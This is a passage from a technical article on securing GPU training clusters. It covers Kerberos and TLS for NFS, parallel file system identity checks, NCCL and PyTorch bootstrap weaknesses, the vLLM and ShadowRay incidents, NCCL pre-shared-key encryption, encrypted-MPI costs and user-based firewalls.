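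With four connections, even `krb5` was 71% slower than AUTH_SYS, so a site that uses `nconnect` should test Kerberos without it. These results come from one setup, and Red Hat labels the article unverified, but other sites have also found `krb5p` slow. In *nfs krb5p performance*, Diprose (2021) reported that `krb5p` ran at about a third of the speed of `krb5` at a research computing centre in Oxford.

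The slowdown from plain `krb5` is more disputed. In a 2023 exchange on the Linux NFS mailing list, *Re: question about the performance impact of sec=krb5*, Wang Yugui cited Microsoft figures of a 53% loss of throughput and 3.2 milliseconds of extra delay. An administrator whose site uses Kerberos for almost all its NFS traffic found the delay implausible because it was longer than the one given for `krb5p`, which does strictly more work. This objection is convincing, and together with Red Hat's single-connection result it suggests that a large slowdown with plain `krb5` has some other cause that a site could look for.

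Encryption seems to slow NFS less with TLS than with `krb5p`. NetApp's *Performance* reports speeds within about 10% of unencrypted NFS when the server's network card does the encryption, and a loss of about 30% in the worst case when the processor does it. The two companies ran different tests, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But one technical reason to expect a difference is that Kerberos encrypts each message with the individual user's key, which makes it impractical to hand the work to a network card in a system with many users. Myklebust and Lever say that hardware support for Kerberos encryption never reached the market.

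Setting up a TLS connection takes extra processor time, and checking client certificates adds to it. This is noticeable mainly when many nodes reconnect at once, for example after the file server fails and a standby takes over. If each of the 514 nodes uses four connections, the standby has to complete

514 × 4 = 2,056 handshakes.

Plain `krb5` over TLS is the sensible combination for a site that wants both user authentication and encryption. NetApp warns that adding `krb5i` or `krb5p` to TLS is redundant and slows the system down.

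Noveck's working group hasn't settled whether speed is an acceptable reason to leave traffic unencrypted. He opposes a general exception, but has suggested as a compromise that sites with heavy NFS traffic could go without encryption until hardware to do the encrypting is available at a reasonable cost.

### Tickets and long jobs

Kerberos is designed for a user who is present to type her password now and then, but a batch job may start in the middle of the night, days after she submitted it.

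At TU Delft, a ticket lasts up to 10 hours, and the user can renew it without a password for up to 7 days. After that, programs get a "Permission denied" error when they open files. They don't stop automatically, so a job can keep occupying its nodes even though it can't save anything.

Suppose the researcher gets her ticket on Monday at 09:00 and submits a job that needs 16 nodes for five days. The job waits in the queue until Thursday at 09:00 and should end on the following Tuesday at 09:00. Her ticket reaches its 7-day limit on Monday, 24 hours too early. If the job can't save its results after that, the site loses

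16 nodes × 8 GPUs × 24 hours = 3,072 GPU-hours.

TU Delft uses Auks, an add-on for Slurm that stores a copy of the user's ticket and passes it to the nodes that run her job. She can renew the stored copy while the job is waiting or running. The machine that stores these copies needs strong protection, since root there could use the ticket of anyone with a job in the system.

Users can get past the 7-day limit by installing a keytab, a file with a long-term key derived from their password. The cluster then obtains new tickets automatically until the password changes, which at TU Delft happens at least every six months. But a thief who copies the keytab can impersonate the user for up to six months instead of a few hours or days. A site that allows keytabs should keep them on one well-protected host and away from the compute nodes.

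Kerberos also restricts how users log in. An administrator named William described a cluster where all shared files need Kerberos, in reply to Burian's request for advice on the Slurm mailing list (*Slurm and Kerberos/GSSAPI*, 2025). Users there have to log in with a password, because an SSH key doesn't give the login node a ticket. They also have to turn off Kerberos login in their SSH program, because it let them in without a password but they then couldn't open their files. Programming tools that connect over SSH in the background don't work smoothly either.

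William's users accept this, and the site sometimes handles personal data, so he prefers the stricter arrangement. The site uses `krb5i` for most directories and `krb5p` for only a few because `krb5p` is slower. He says the system has many parts and took a while to get working.

These restrictions conflict with the short-lived SSH certificates that Isambard uses, because a certificate, like an SSH key, doesn't produce a Kerberos ticket. A site that wants both needs another way to obtain tickets. William's nodes use constrained delegation, which means the directory service permits them to request file server tickets on behalf of users. An administrator should check exactly what this allows, because in some configurations a node can request a ticket for a user who has never logged in to it, and root on that node can then reach the chemist's files.

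### NFS over RDMA

Some clusters run NFS over RDMA to reduce the load on processors, which leaves fewer ways to secure the traffic. RPC-with-TLS works over TCP and UDP but doesn't cover RDMA. The current version of the RPC-over-RDMA protocol gives the two machines no way to authenticate each other. Noveck calls the use of AUTH_SYS on such connections inherently problematic. Developers are working on authentication for version 2 of the protocol, and the draft lists encryption as a further need.

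Kerberos can still authenticate users over RDMA because it adds proof of the user's identity to each request and doesn't depend on the connection. But `krb5i` and `krb5p` lose much of RDMA's benefit because the processor has to check or encrypt data that the network card would otherwise place directly in memory.

As a practical compromise, the example cluster could serve home directories over TCP with mutual TLS and use RDMA only for training data that every user may read. If the server exports the training data read-only, a user who sends a false UID gains no extra access to it. An eavesdropper could still read the data in transit, so this arrangement isn't suitable for confidential datasets.

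### Whether AUTH_SYS is enough where root is trustworthy

Many HPC administrators know this and still use AUTH_SYS. They argue that every UID that reaches the server is correct if only administrators have root on every permitted machine. Using AUTH_SYS also avoids expired tickets, slower transfers and an extra service that can stop the whole cluster when it fails.

Denis (2023) reports in *NFS4 secure port* that AUTH_SYS with privileged ports had worked well at an HPC facility under NFS version 3. He found that under version 4, the same storage system, Dell's OneFS, no longer enforced the port check. Any user with SSH access to a node could therefore contact the server with an ordinary program and claim any UID. Users could also relay a connection from their own computer through a node, and the server would see a permitted address.

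This did not require becoming root. The administrators still controlled root, but the argument also depended on a server setting that changed when the site moved to a newer version of NFS. Dell's answer had been to use Kerberos. Denis thought the server should instead refuse by default to combine NFS version 4 with AUTH_SYS, so that administrators would not be surprised. He could either turn version 4 off or add firewall rules to every client.

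The argument therefore needs several conditions to hold together:

- Only trusted people can become root on any permitted machine, including inside containers that have extra privileges.
- The server rejects connections from unprivileged ports in every NFS version it offers.
- No other machine can take a permitted address.

An administrator can test the port rule by trying to connect directly from an ordinary account and checking that the server refuses under each version. The address rule depends on how well the site controls its network, and mutual TLS can replace that rule. Control over root is the hardest condition to verify. The 2020 intruders gained root access at European centres whose administrators had meant to keep it to themselves.

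Noveck's draft partly allows for the administrators' view. He considers much of what it advises against unobjectionable on a closed network with so much trust that every node could have the same root password, and he holds whoever builds the network responsible for the decision to work that way. But in larger organizations, he considers it a mistake to assume that nobody inside will attack.

A research group with ten users and its own small cluster gains little from Kerberos. A cluster with hundreds of users from several organizations should at least require mutual TLS, and should use Kerberos for directories that one project must keep private from another. Administrators can make these changes one export at a time, because a Linux server can set a different security mode for each export.

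### Lustre, Storage Scale and BeeGFS

Large clusters often store training data on a parallel file system, which spreads files over many servers to increase speed. The three common ones differ in how they identify machines, but in their usual configurations they all rely on the client node to report the user's UID.

| File system | How it identifies a node | Can it limit a node's claims about users? |
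|---|---|---|
| Lustre | By network address, or with a shared-secret key or Kerberos | Yes, with nodemap or Kerberos |
| IBM Storage Scale | With keys that belong to the node's cluster | Partly, for nodes in a separate cluster |
| BeeGFS | With a secret file that servers and clients share | No |

Lustre gives an administrator the most control. Its nodemap feature groups client nodes by network address and applies separate rules to each group. A rule can translate UIDs, treat root and all unlisted users as anonymous, and confine the group to one directory. If a nodemap for a physics project lists only the physicists' UIDs, root on one of its nodes can't pass as the chemist, because the server changes 1042 to the anonymous UID. This is similar to Noveck's recommendation for NFS to limit which users are accepted. It works best when a site reserves certain nodes for a project, because on a cluster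 where any node may run anyone's job, the list has to include every UID.

Nodemap by itself relies on addresses, so Lustre also supports shared-secret keys that let clients and servers authenticate each other and encrypt their traffic. These keys are symmetric, like the MUNGE key, but a site can give each nodemap its own, so a stolen key affects only one group of clients. Lustre's Kerberos mode can authenticate individual users, but it has the same ticket problems as Kerberos on NFS.

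In IBM Storage Scale, formerly GPFS, each node runs a full copy of the file system software and checks permissions itself. Root on a node in the storage cluster can therefore read any file, since no intermediate server applies root squash. A safer design puts the compute nodes in a separate cluster that mounts the file system remotely, so that the storage cluster can squash root and translate UIDs for them. A claim to be UID 1042 still succeeds unless UID translation is set up to exclude that user.

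BeeGFS uses one secret file for all its servers and clients. A machine without the file can't connect, which is an improvement on an address list. But every client holds the same secret, so if anyone steals it from one client, the administrator has to replace it everywhere. The secret also doesn't authenticate users. Root on any client can claim UID 1042, much as root on an enrolled node can with AUTH_SYS over mutual TLS, and BeeGFS has no Kerberos mode to prevent it.

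## How MPI, NCCL and PyTorch processes connect to one another

When `srun` starts the researcher's 128 ranks on 16 nodes, none of them has the others' network addresses. Slurm has by then checked her MUNGE credential and her job credential, but the ranks use neither when they connect to one another. The checks on those connections depend on the communication library.

### MPI and PMIx

An MPI program needs a launcher, such as `srun` or MPI's own `mpirun`, to start the ranks and give each one its number. The ranks can then exchange addresses through PMIx (Process Management Interface for Exascale). With `srun`, this happens as follows:

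1. On each node, slurmstepd runs a PMIx server for the job and gives the ranks that server's local address.
2. Each rank connects to the PMIx server on its own node.
3. The rank prepares its network connection and gives the server the address where other ranks can reach it.
4. The 16 servers exchange the addresses they have collected, until each has all 128.
5. When rank 5 first needs to send data to rank 90, it looks up the address and connects directly.

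In step 2, the PMIx server compares the UID and GID of the connecting process with those of the job's user. This is meant to stop another user's process on the same node from registering as a rank. A site can also build PMIx to use MUNGE for this check. Step 4 takes place between Slurm's own programs, and is the part that failed at Manitoba under Slurm's TLS.

By step 5, PMIx has finished. Rank 90 receives a connection from a process that identifies itself as rank 5, but receives no evidence that this is true. A false rank could therefore receive some of the job's data or send wrong numbers into the calculation. Prout and colleagues note that MPI libraries don't encrypt the data either, so someone who can watch the network could read it without connecting.

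### The NCCL unique ID

NCCL has no launcher. NVIDIA's *Setup*, the installation chapter of the library's user guide, explains that NCCL relies on the application to start the processes and to provide a first means of communication between them. The researcher's job connects in these steps:

1. Rank 0 calls the function `ncclGetUniqueId`. NCCL opens a port on rank 0's node and returns a unique ID, which contains the port's address and a random 64-bit number.
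2. The program sends this ID to the other 127 ranks "out-of-band", meaning by some route other than NCCL. According to NVIDIA's *Creating a Communicator*, any route between the processors will do, for example MPI or an ordinary network connection.
3. Each rank calls `ncclCommInitRank` with the ID, the total number of ranks and its own rank number.
4. Each rank connects to the address in the ID and reports the address on which it is listening. In return it learns the address of the next rank, so that the ranks form a ring.
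5. The ranks pass all their addresses around the ring. This completes the stage that NCCL calls bootstrap, and they can then open the connections that carry training data.

The resulting group of ranks is called a communicator, and a program can enlarge it later. In RCCL, AMD's version of NCCL, one existing rank obtains a new ID and sends it to the new ranks, as AMD's *Communicator Creation and Management Functions* describes.

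In both cases, any process that has the ID and can reach the port can claim a place in the communicator. The number of places is fixed, so an intruder would have to take the place of a genuine rank. The job would then probably stop with an error when the genuine rank tried to connect, but that error is not designed as a security check.

### Why the 64-bit "magic" value isn't authentication

At the start of each TCP connection, NCCL sends a 64-bit number called a magic value. The receiving process drops the connection if the number is wrong. This check is meant to catch accidents, such as a rank connecting to a port that now belongs to a different job, rather than to serve as a password.

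NCCL's bootstrap connections use the random number from the unique ID as their magic value. Other connections, including the ones that set up InfiniBand links (a common type of RDMA network), use a built-in default that anyone can look up in the source code.

AMD's *Environment Variables* suggests setting `NCCL_SOCKET_MAGIC` to the Slurm job number instead of leaving it at the default. AMD recommends this only to reduce accidental cross-talk between jobs that share nodes and ports. It wouldn't stop an attacker, because Slurm by default lets every user list other people's jobs and their numbers.

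The random number in the unique ID is much harder to guess, since there are

2<sup>64</sup> ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>

possible values. But the ranks send it unencrypted, so anyone who can watch one connection can copy it. All 128 ranks also use the same number, which means that it can't show which rank is connecting. NCCL checks it only once per connection, and someone who can alter traffic on the network could still change the data that follows.

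### PyTorch's TCPStore

Whether the unique ID stays secret also depends on how the program distributes it. PyTorch normally uses TCPStore, a small database that runs inside one of the job's processes, usually rank 0. The other ranks get its address and port from two environment variables. They can then write a value under a name, read a value by its name, or wait for a value to appear. Rank 0 writes the NCCL unique ID into the store, and the other 127 ranks read it.

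TCPStore doesn't require a password, a key or even a UID, so anyone who can reach its port can read the unique ID, including the random number, or replace it.

PyTorch's security policy lists TCPStore among the functions that have no authorization and send messages unencrypted, and it restricts them to internal networks. It also warns that anyone with access to the network can run code with the privileges of the user who started the program. One reason is that Python programs often exchange data in the pickle format, and loading a pickled object can run code contained in it.

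"Internal network" is a weak condition for a cluster because all 517 machines in the example cluster meet it. A researcher who fully follows PyTorch's policy still leaves her job open to her colleagues' accounts and to anyone who has stolen one of those accounts. PyTorch leaves the site to decide who can reach the port, and the site should use firewalls to enforce that decision.

### The vLLM advisory

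A program can also expose a TCPStore more widely than its user intended. vLLM, an open-source program that serves language models, can split its work between machines. It then has to move intermediate results, the key-value cache, from one machine to another. One of the components that did this, `PyNcclPipe`, used a TCPStore to set up its connections.

The administrator gave this component a private IP address through the option `--kv-ip`, and vLLM's documentation said the address had to be on a secured network. But according to the vLLM project's advisory GHSA-hjq4-87xh-g4fv, published in May 2025, the store listened on all of the machine's network interfaces, because PyTorch used the address only to tell clients where to connect. The service also loaded pickled objects from whoever connected, so an outsider who reached the port could take control of the vLLM process.

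The advisory for CVE-2025-47277 rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. The flaw affected vLLM versions from 0.6.5 up to but not including 0.8.5, and only installations that used `PyNcclPipe` with the older engine. The fix makes the store listen on the address the administrator chose. PyTorch's developers regard listening on all interfaces as intended behavior, so other programs that use TCPStore may have the same problem.

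The example cluster's compute nodes have only private addresses, so a store there would be open to the rest of the cluster but not to the internet. The login nodes also have a public address, so a user who tested the same program there could expose the store to the internet unless a firewall blocked the port. An administrator can find this mistake in the list of listening ports, which shows the address on which each program accepts connections. Configuration files don't show the mistake, because the configured address is correct.

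NCCL has a similar setting, `NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME`, which selects the network interfaces it uses. NVIDIA's *Environment Variables* explains that the value is a prefix, so `eth` selects every interface whose name starts with `eth`. Selecting exactly one interface requires an equals sign before the name, as in `=eth0`. If the variable is unset, NCCL selects interfaces automatically, giving priority to those whose names start with `ib`, which are usually InfiniBand.

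An administrator can set such variables for a whole machine in a configuration file, but users may be able to override them. In AMD's version, a file in the user's home directory takes precedence over the system-wide file. These variables help careful users keep traffic on the right network, but they shouldn't count as access control.

### Ray and the ShadowRay attacks

Ray is a framework for running Python programs across many machines, and AI developers often use it to train and serve models. For years, neither its web dashboard nor its interface for submitting jobs had a login. Anyone who could reach the job interface could use it to run any program on the cluster under the account that had started Ray.

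In 2023, security researchers reported this as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, which develops Ray, disputed the report, arguing that Ray is meant to run users' code and that its documentation told users to keep it on a trusted network. PyTorch takes the same position on TCPStore.

The security company Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had been using exposed Ray servers for about seven months. In these attacks, which Oligo named ShadowRay, the attackers ran cryptocurrency miners on the GPUs and took passwords and access keys for other services from the servers. In November 2025, Oligo described a second wave, in which attackers used Ray's job scheduling to spread their software from machine to machine.

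Anyscale was right that the software worked as designed, but many people had evidently run it on networks that were not private. The security of an unauthenticated service depends on every user configuring the network correctly, and users often open a dashboard to other machines just to view it from their laptops.

Version 2.52 of Ray, released in late 2025, added token authentication, which requires clients to include a secret string with their requests. It was off by default at release. All the machines and users of a Ray cluster share the same token, so it can't be used to tell authorized users apart. Token authentication doesn't encrypt traffic, and anyone who can copy the token from the network can use it.

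On a Slurm cluster, a user typically starts Ray inside her own job. Only that job needs the token, so adding one takes little work. Without the token, another user could send programs to the researcher's Ray server and run them under UID 20417, and Slurm would record only the researcher's original job.

### NCCL's optional encryption

NVIDIA's user guide now describes a similar but stronger option for NCCL. A program can call `ncclSetEncryption` to give the library a pre-shared key (PSK), and NCCL then uses TLS 1.3 for its own TCP connections. Both ends prove they have the key before exchanging any data, and they derive new encryption keys for each connection.

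NCCL 2.32 probably introduced `ncclSetEncryption`. The contents page of NVIDIA's 2.32 guide lists the function, while NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.31.2* doesn't mention encryption among the new features. AMD's list of communicator functions for RCCL doesn't include the function, so sites with AMD GPUs may not have the same option.

NCCL supports TLS only if whoever built it selected OpenSSL 3 as the TLS backend, so the version number alone doesn't show whether a given copy can encrypt. Many researchers use a copy that came with PyTorch and was compiled by someone else. If a program configures a key and NCCL can't use it, NCCL returns an error instead of continuing unencrypted.

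An administrator also can't turn encryption on for everyone. The guide to NCCL 2.32 lists no environment variable for the key, so each application has to call the function itself. NCCL stores the key once for the whole process, so in principle a PyTorch script could set it in the copy of NCCL that PyTorch uses, before PyTorch creates its first communicator.

### Getting the key to every rank

All 128 ranks need the same key before the first of them creates a unique ID. NVIDIA leaves the distribution to the application. For the researcher's job, a reasonable procedure would be:

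1. Her batch script, which runs on the first of the 16 nodes, reads 32 bytes from the operating system's random number generator and writes them as 64 hexadecimal characters.
2. `srun` passes this text to the ranks in an environment variable.
3. Each rank gives the key to `ncclSetEncryption` before any other NCCL call, and then deletes the variable so that programs it starts later don't inherit it.
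4. Rank 0 creates the unique ID and distributes it as before.
5. The ranks keep the same key until the job ends. The next job generates a new one.

The conversion to hexadecimal in the first step matters because NCCL expects a text of at least 32 bytes that ends with a zero byte. If the script used the random bytes directly, one of them might be zero, and the text would end there. The chance of at least one zero among 32 random bytes is

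1 − (255/256)<sup>32</sup> ≈ 12%.

About one job in eight would therefore have a key that is too short.

The script should create the key when it runs. A key written into the script would stay the same from job to job, and anyone with a copy of the script would have it. How the key is sent determines who else can read it.

| Route | Who could read the key |
|---|---|
| Environment variable through `srun`, with Slurm's TLS | Root on the job's 16 nodes |
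| Environment variable through `srun`, without TLS | The same, and anyone who can watch the network between those nodes |
| File in the home directory, with AUTH_SYS | Root on any of the 514 login and compute nodes, and anyone who can watch unencrypted NFS traffic |
| Argument on the command line | The same as for an environment variable, and any user on the same node who can list other people's processes |
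| TCPStore | Anyone who can reach the store's port |

The last row is easy to get wrong, because a program that already uses TCPStore for the unique ID could send the key the same way with one more line of code. The key would then give no protection against someone who can reach the store. Passing the key on the command line is also a poor choice because other users can see it there, although MIT Lincoln Laboratory prevents this with a Linux setting that hides other users' processes.

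A securely distributed key also limits the damage that an exposed unique ID can do. If someone replaces the ID in the store so that the ranks connect to a different machine, that machine can't complete the TLS handshake without the key, and the job fails without sending its data there.

A PSK is a symmetric key, so any process that has it can impersonate any rank. This is less serious than with MUNGE, because the researcher's ranks all belong to her and already share their data, and no one can use a stolen key to join the next job. The PSK comes close to limiting the trust zone to one job.

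### What NCCL's TLS doesn't cover

The encryption applies to TCP connections that NCCL makes through its own socket code. On a GPU cluster with a fast network, these connections carry a small part of the traffic.

| Traffic | Does the PSK protect it? |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap and coordination over TCP | Yes |
| Training data over NCCL's built-in Socket transport | Yes |
| NCCL services that use the same socket code | Yes |
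| Training data over InfiniBand or other RDMA | No |
| NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs | No |
| Shared memory on one node | No |
| Transfers that the GPUs control themselves | No |
| Plug-ins that replace NCCL's network or bootstrap code | No |
| The launcher, the PSK's delivery and the unique ID's delivery | No, the application has to protect them |

The PSK would keep a stranger out of the bootstrap, but training data sent by RDMA would still cross the network unencrypted. Protecting RDMA traffic requires other measures that involve the network cards and switches.

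NVLink and shared memory usually connect GPUs inside one node, where root can read the job's memory anyway, so their absence from the list matters little. Some newer systems also use NVLink between nodes. In those systems, unencrypted data leaves the node, but it travels over separate cables rather than the ordinary network.

Plug-ins are worth checking because, if the user doesn't name a network plug-in, NCCL looks for a file with a standard name and loads it if it exists. If a site has such a file and turns on encryption, NCCL's TLS may cover much less than expected.

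NCCL's `NCCL_OOB_NET_ENABLE` setting can have a similar effect. It moves part of the startup exchange from ordinary sockets to the network that NCCL uses for training data. If that network is InfiniBand, TLS probably no longer protects that part, because TLS covers only the sockets.

A user who needs to encrypt all the training data sent between nodes can set `NCCL_NET=Socket`, which forces NCCL to use TCP. The data then goes through TLS, but the job loses the speed of RDMA. That may be acceptable for a small job on confidential data, but it would make little sense for a job on hundreds of nodes, where ranks spend much of their time exchanging results.

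### How much encryption slows MPI down

Researchers have measured encryption overhead more thoroughly for MPI than for NCCL. *Performance Evaluation and Modeling of Cryptographic Libraries for MPI Communications* (Naser, Sadeghi Lahijani and colleagues, 2020) added AES-GCM encryption to two MPI libraries and compared four cryptographic libraries. AES-GCM is a standard method that hides a message and detects changes to it. The table gives the extra time with BoringSSL, Google's version of OpenSSL, which was about as fast as OpenSSL and much faster than the other two.

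| Test | 10 Gbps Ethernet | 40 Gbps InfiniBand |
|---|---|---|
| 256-byte messages between two processes | 5.9% | 80.9% |
| 2 MB messages between two processes | 78.3% | 215.2% |
| Average of the NAS benchmarks, 64 processes on 8 nodes | 12.75% | 17.93% |

In the first two tests, two processes only sent messages back and forth, and encryption made a message take more than three times as long in the worst case. The NAS benchmarks imitate real scientific programs, which also spend time calculating, so the slowdown was much smaller. These results are a better guide for a site than the first two, but the slowdown on its own cluster may not be exactly 18%. A program that communicates more, or a faster network, would make the percentage higher.

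The faster network had the larger overhead because encryption takes the same time on both. Naser, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *CryptMPI*, give figures that make this clear. On 40 Gbps InfiniBand, 1 MB messages traveled at 3.0 GB/s without encryption and at 1.2 GB/s with a straightforward implementation. In that implementation the sender encrypts the whole message, transmits it, and only then can the receiver start to decrypt. At 3.0 GB/s, the transmission takes 0.33 milliseconds. At 1.2 GB/s, the whole process takes 0.83. The remaining 0.5 milliseconds must be encryption and decryption, or about 0.25 each, which corresponds to

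1 MB ÷ 0.25 ms = 4 GB/s.

A single processor core was therefore slightly faster than the network, but it had to process every message twice. Today's cluster networks are often ten times as fast as the one in this test, but processor cores have not sped up as much.

CryptMPI, Naser and colleagues' library, reduces the delay that encryption adds. It splits messages of 64 KB or more into pieces, so that the sender can encrypt one piece while the previous one is on its way. It also uses several processor cores at once, on the assumption that compute nodes have more cores than their programs need.

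A rough calculation shows what the first change can do. If the sender divides the 1 MB message into 8 pieces, the encryption of all but the first piece and the decryption of all but the last overlap with transmission. The total time is then about

0.03 + 0.33 + 0.03 ≈ 0.4 ms,

or 2.5 GB/s with a single core at each end. This leaves out the fixed cost of handling each piece, so a real program would be somewhat slower.

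Dividing a message also lets an attacker reorder or omit pieces, even though AES-GCM protects each one. CryptMPI therefore numbers the pieces, marks the last one, and uses a different key for each large message. It also needs separate main keys for large and small messages, because using one key for both would let an attacker forge large messages.

IPsec is an alternative that needs no change to MPI, since the operating system encrypts all traffic between two machines. In the same study, IPsec reached only about a third of the speed of a 10 Gbps network with 1 MB messages, and running more transfers at once didn't increase the total. Prout and colleagues reject IPsec for HPC because it prevents network cards from doing much of the work they normally take over from the processor.

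### What encryption would cost in training

Training depends heavily on an operation called all-reduce, which adds up the results from all GPUs and gives every GPU the total. In the common ring method, each of *N* GPUs passes pieces of the data to its neighbor, first to add them up and then to distribute the sums. For *D* bytes of results, each GPU sends

2 × (*N* − 1)/*N* × *D*

bytes and receives the same amount. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) examines this operation between GPUs in trusted execution environments, which protect a program's data from the rest of the machine. Each GPU has to encrypt every piece it sends and decrypt every piece it receives, and it also has to create or check an authentication tag each time.

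With 128 GPUs and 1 GB of results, each GPU would encrypt 1.98 GB and decrypt the same amount in every training step. At the 4 GB/s calculated above, this would keep one processor core busy for about a second. The delay to the job would be shorter than that, because PyTorch starts the exchange while the GPU is still calculating, and several cores could share the work. But a large training job may take hundreds of thousands of steps, so even a tenth of a second of delay per step would add hours.

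Authentication without encryption of the data would be much cheaper, because the ranks would do it only once per connection. Suppose each of the 128 ranks connects to all the others and each handshake takes 2 milliseconds. One rank then needs

127 × 2 ms ≈ 0.25 seconds

for the whole job. This would stop a process without the key from joining. It wouldn't protect the data from someone who can read or change packets on the network, but on a cluster whose switches are under the administrators' control, that is a less likely attacker than another user with an ordinary account. Performance is therefore a good argument against encrypting every message, but not against checking who connects.

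### Why few clusters use encrypted MPI

Several early attempts to encrypt MPI messages weren't secure. ES-MPICH2, the first MPI library with encryption, used a mode of AES in which identical blocks of data produce identical encrypted blocks, so patterns in the data remain visible. VAN-MPICH2 took its keys from overlapping parts of one long key, which can let someone who compares the encrypted messages learn their contents. According to Naser and colleagues, none of the earlier systems could reliably detect changes to a message.

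The later work corrected these mistakes but stayed close to a research prototype. In their comparison of cryptographic libraries, Naser and colleagues wrote the key into the source code and left key distribution for future work. That was enough to measure speed, but a site couldn't use it because giving each job its own key is the difficult part. CryptMPI uses public-key encryption to distribute the key, which hides it from eavesdroppers. The ranks would still need a way to verify that a public key belongs to another rank of the same job.

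Both projects also covered only part of MPI. The first encrypted ordinary messages and four group operations, but not all-reduce. CryptMPI concentrated on messages between two ranks. Neither considered replay, in which an attacker records an encrypted message and sends it again later. CryptMPI assumes that the compute nodes are secure, so it does not protect against an intruder who already has root on one of them.

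Prout and colleagues doubt that better libraries would solve the problem. Users run their own code, but also large open-source frameworks and commercial software that a computing center can't modify, and the center can't maintain its own secure version of every project. Training doesn't help for long at a university, where a new class of students arrives every fall. Prout and colleagues conclude that a center should secure the system around the programs instead.

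This argument is strong for university clusters, which run such varied software that no single change would reach everyone, but weaker for GPU training, where most jobs depend on PyTorch and NCCL. If PyTorch obtained a key from the launcher and passed it to NCCL automatically, a large share of users would have authenticated bootstrap connections without changing their code. TCPStore would need a similar check, or the ranks would still exchange their first messages through a port open to everyone.

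## Restricting network and RDMA traffic between users' jobs

A computing center that can't change its users' programs can still control which processes may connect to each other. MIT Lincoln Laboratory does this with a firewall that checks which user owns the process at each end of a connection. An ordinary firewall checks addresses and port numbers, which are of little use on a cluster because the scheduler can place anyone's job on any node and users choose their own ports.

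### How the user-based firewall works

*Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2016) describes two background services that run on every node. One, netid, accepts or rejects new connections, and the other, ident2, finds out which user owns a connection.

Suppose the researcher's TCPStore is listening on port 29500 of node 37, and a colleague with UID 20533 tries to connect to it from node 212:

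1. The first packet reaches node 37. Netfilter, the packet filter in the Linux kernel, holds it and passes it to netid.
2. netid gets the listener's identity from ident2 on its own node: UID 20417 and the researcher's private group.
3. ident2 on node 37 sends a query to ident2 on node 212. That service finds the connection in its own kernel, looks for the process that has it open, and returns the process's UID, primary group and other groups.
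4. netid compares the two identities and rejects the connection.
5. Node 37 drops the packet and notifies node 212, so the colleague's program stops retrying.

netid accepts a connection if any of these conditions holds:

- The same user owns both processes.
- The connecting process belongs to the listening process's primary group.
- The listening port is below 1024.
- Either user is on a list of exempt accounts, which is meant for system services.

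The group rule is safe only if each user has a private default group. If everyone's default group were `users`, the rule would allow every connection. A researcher can share a service with her project by switching to the project's group with `newgrp` before starting the service, and Slurm keeps that group when it launches her job.

The firewall checks who is connecting to TCPStore and Ray, without any change to their code. Prout and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that it also prevents two users' programs from accidentally corrupting each other's data if they choose the same port.

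Restricting traffic between users' jobs doesn't protect Slurm's own ports, because the site has to exempt services that every user needs to reach. Someone with a stolen MUNGE key can still contact slurmd on port 6818.

### What the firewall costs

Once netid has accepted a connection, netfilter passes the remaining packets without another query. In the 2016 tests on 10 Gbps Ethernet, Prout and colleagues saw no perceptible difference in the speed of large transfers.

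The firewall made short connections much slower. In a second test, each thread of a program opened 1,000 connections and sent one byte over each. The test took about 90% longer with the firewall on for one to seven threads, and the slowdown grew from eight threads upward. A library that notifies ident2 of new connections in advance reduced the extra time to about 35% for up to five threads, but didn't help above eight.

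A training job opens most of its connections at the start and keeps them for hours, so the delay would hardly matter. It would matter more for a web service or database that opens a new connection for every small request.

A very large job could run into a different limit. By default, the kernel holds at most 1,024 packets for netid and drops any others. A job on all 512 compute nodes has

512 × 8 = 4,096 ranks,

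and all of them may contact TCPStore on one node at nearly the same moment. The dropped connections would normally be retried, but the job would start more slowly. An administrator can avoid this by raising the limit.

### Why the sending node has to be honest

In step 3, the colleague's identity comes from node 212. ident2 accepts messages only from privileged ports and permitted addresses, so an ordinary user can't send a false reply. But root on node 212 can replace ident2 with a program that always returns UID 20417, and node 37 would then accept the connection. Signing the replies wouldn't help, because root could also use the node's signing key.

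The firewall therefore separates ordinary users from one another, including an intruder who has stolen an ordinary account, but it doesn't restrain a node whose root user is hostile. Like the file server's privileged-port check, it depends on root being trustworthy and is worth having for the same reason.

UDP, which sends packets without first opening a connection, is harder to check. A program can send a packet and exit before ident2 finds the program's owner, and the firewall may then drop legitimate traffic.

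### Why RDMA needs separate treatment

Netfilter is part of the kernel, which RDMA bypasses. Two ranks set up an RDMA connection as follows:

1. Each rank asks its kernel for a queue pair, which consists of a queue for sending and a queue for receiving. The network card gives the queue pair a number.
2. Each rank registers the memory that the other may use. The card returns a memory key for that region.
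3. The ranks exchange their queue pair numbers, memory addresses and memory keys, usually over TCP.
4. From then on, each rank gives its requests directly to its network card. The card at the other end checks the numbers and reads or writes the memory.

The fourth step doesn't involve the receiving machine's processor, as *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) explains for what it calls one-sided operations. Netid therefore can't inspect any packets during this step.

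The firewall can still block the TCP connection in step 3, so, according to Prout and colleagues, it indirectly controls most RDMA programs. It does not control programs that set up their connections through InfiniBand's own connection manager, or any that obtain or guess the numbers in some other way.

After setup, protection depends on values that the network cards check:

| Value | Purpose | Who assigns it | Who checks it |
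|---|---|---|---|
| Queue pair number | Identifies one end of a connection | The network card at that end | The receiving card |
| Packet sequence number | Keeps packets in order | The program or the connection manager sets the first one | The receiving card |
| Memory key | Permits access to a registered region | The card in the machine that owns the memory | The same card, on every request |
| Protection domain | Determines which queue pairs may use which regions | The program | The card in the machine that owns the memory |
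| Partition key | Determines which nodes may communicate | The subnet manager | The receiving card, and the switches if the site turns this on |

The subnet manager assigns addresses on an InfiniBand network and writes a list of permitted partition keys into each network card, which drops packets whose key isn't listed. The list applies to the card's whole port, so every process on the node can use any key on the list. Partition keys can therefore separate two nodes, but not two users on the same node.

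### Tests of RDMA's protections

RDMA packets are normally unencrypted, so an attacker who can watch the network can copy these values. Otherwise, the attacker has to guess them. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) argued that memory keys weren't really secret, but left actual attacks for future work.

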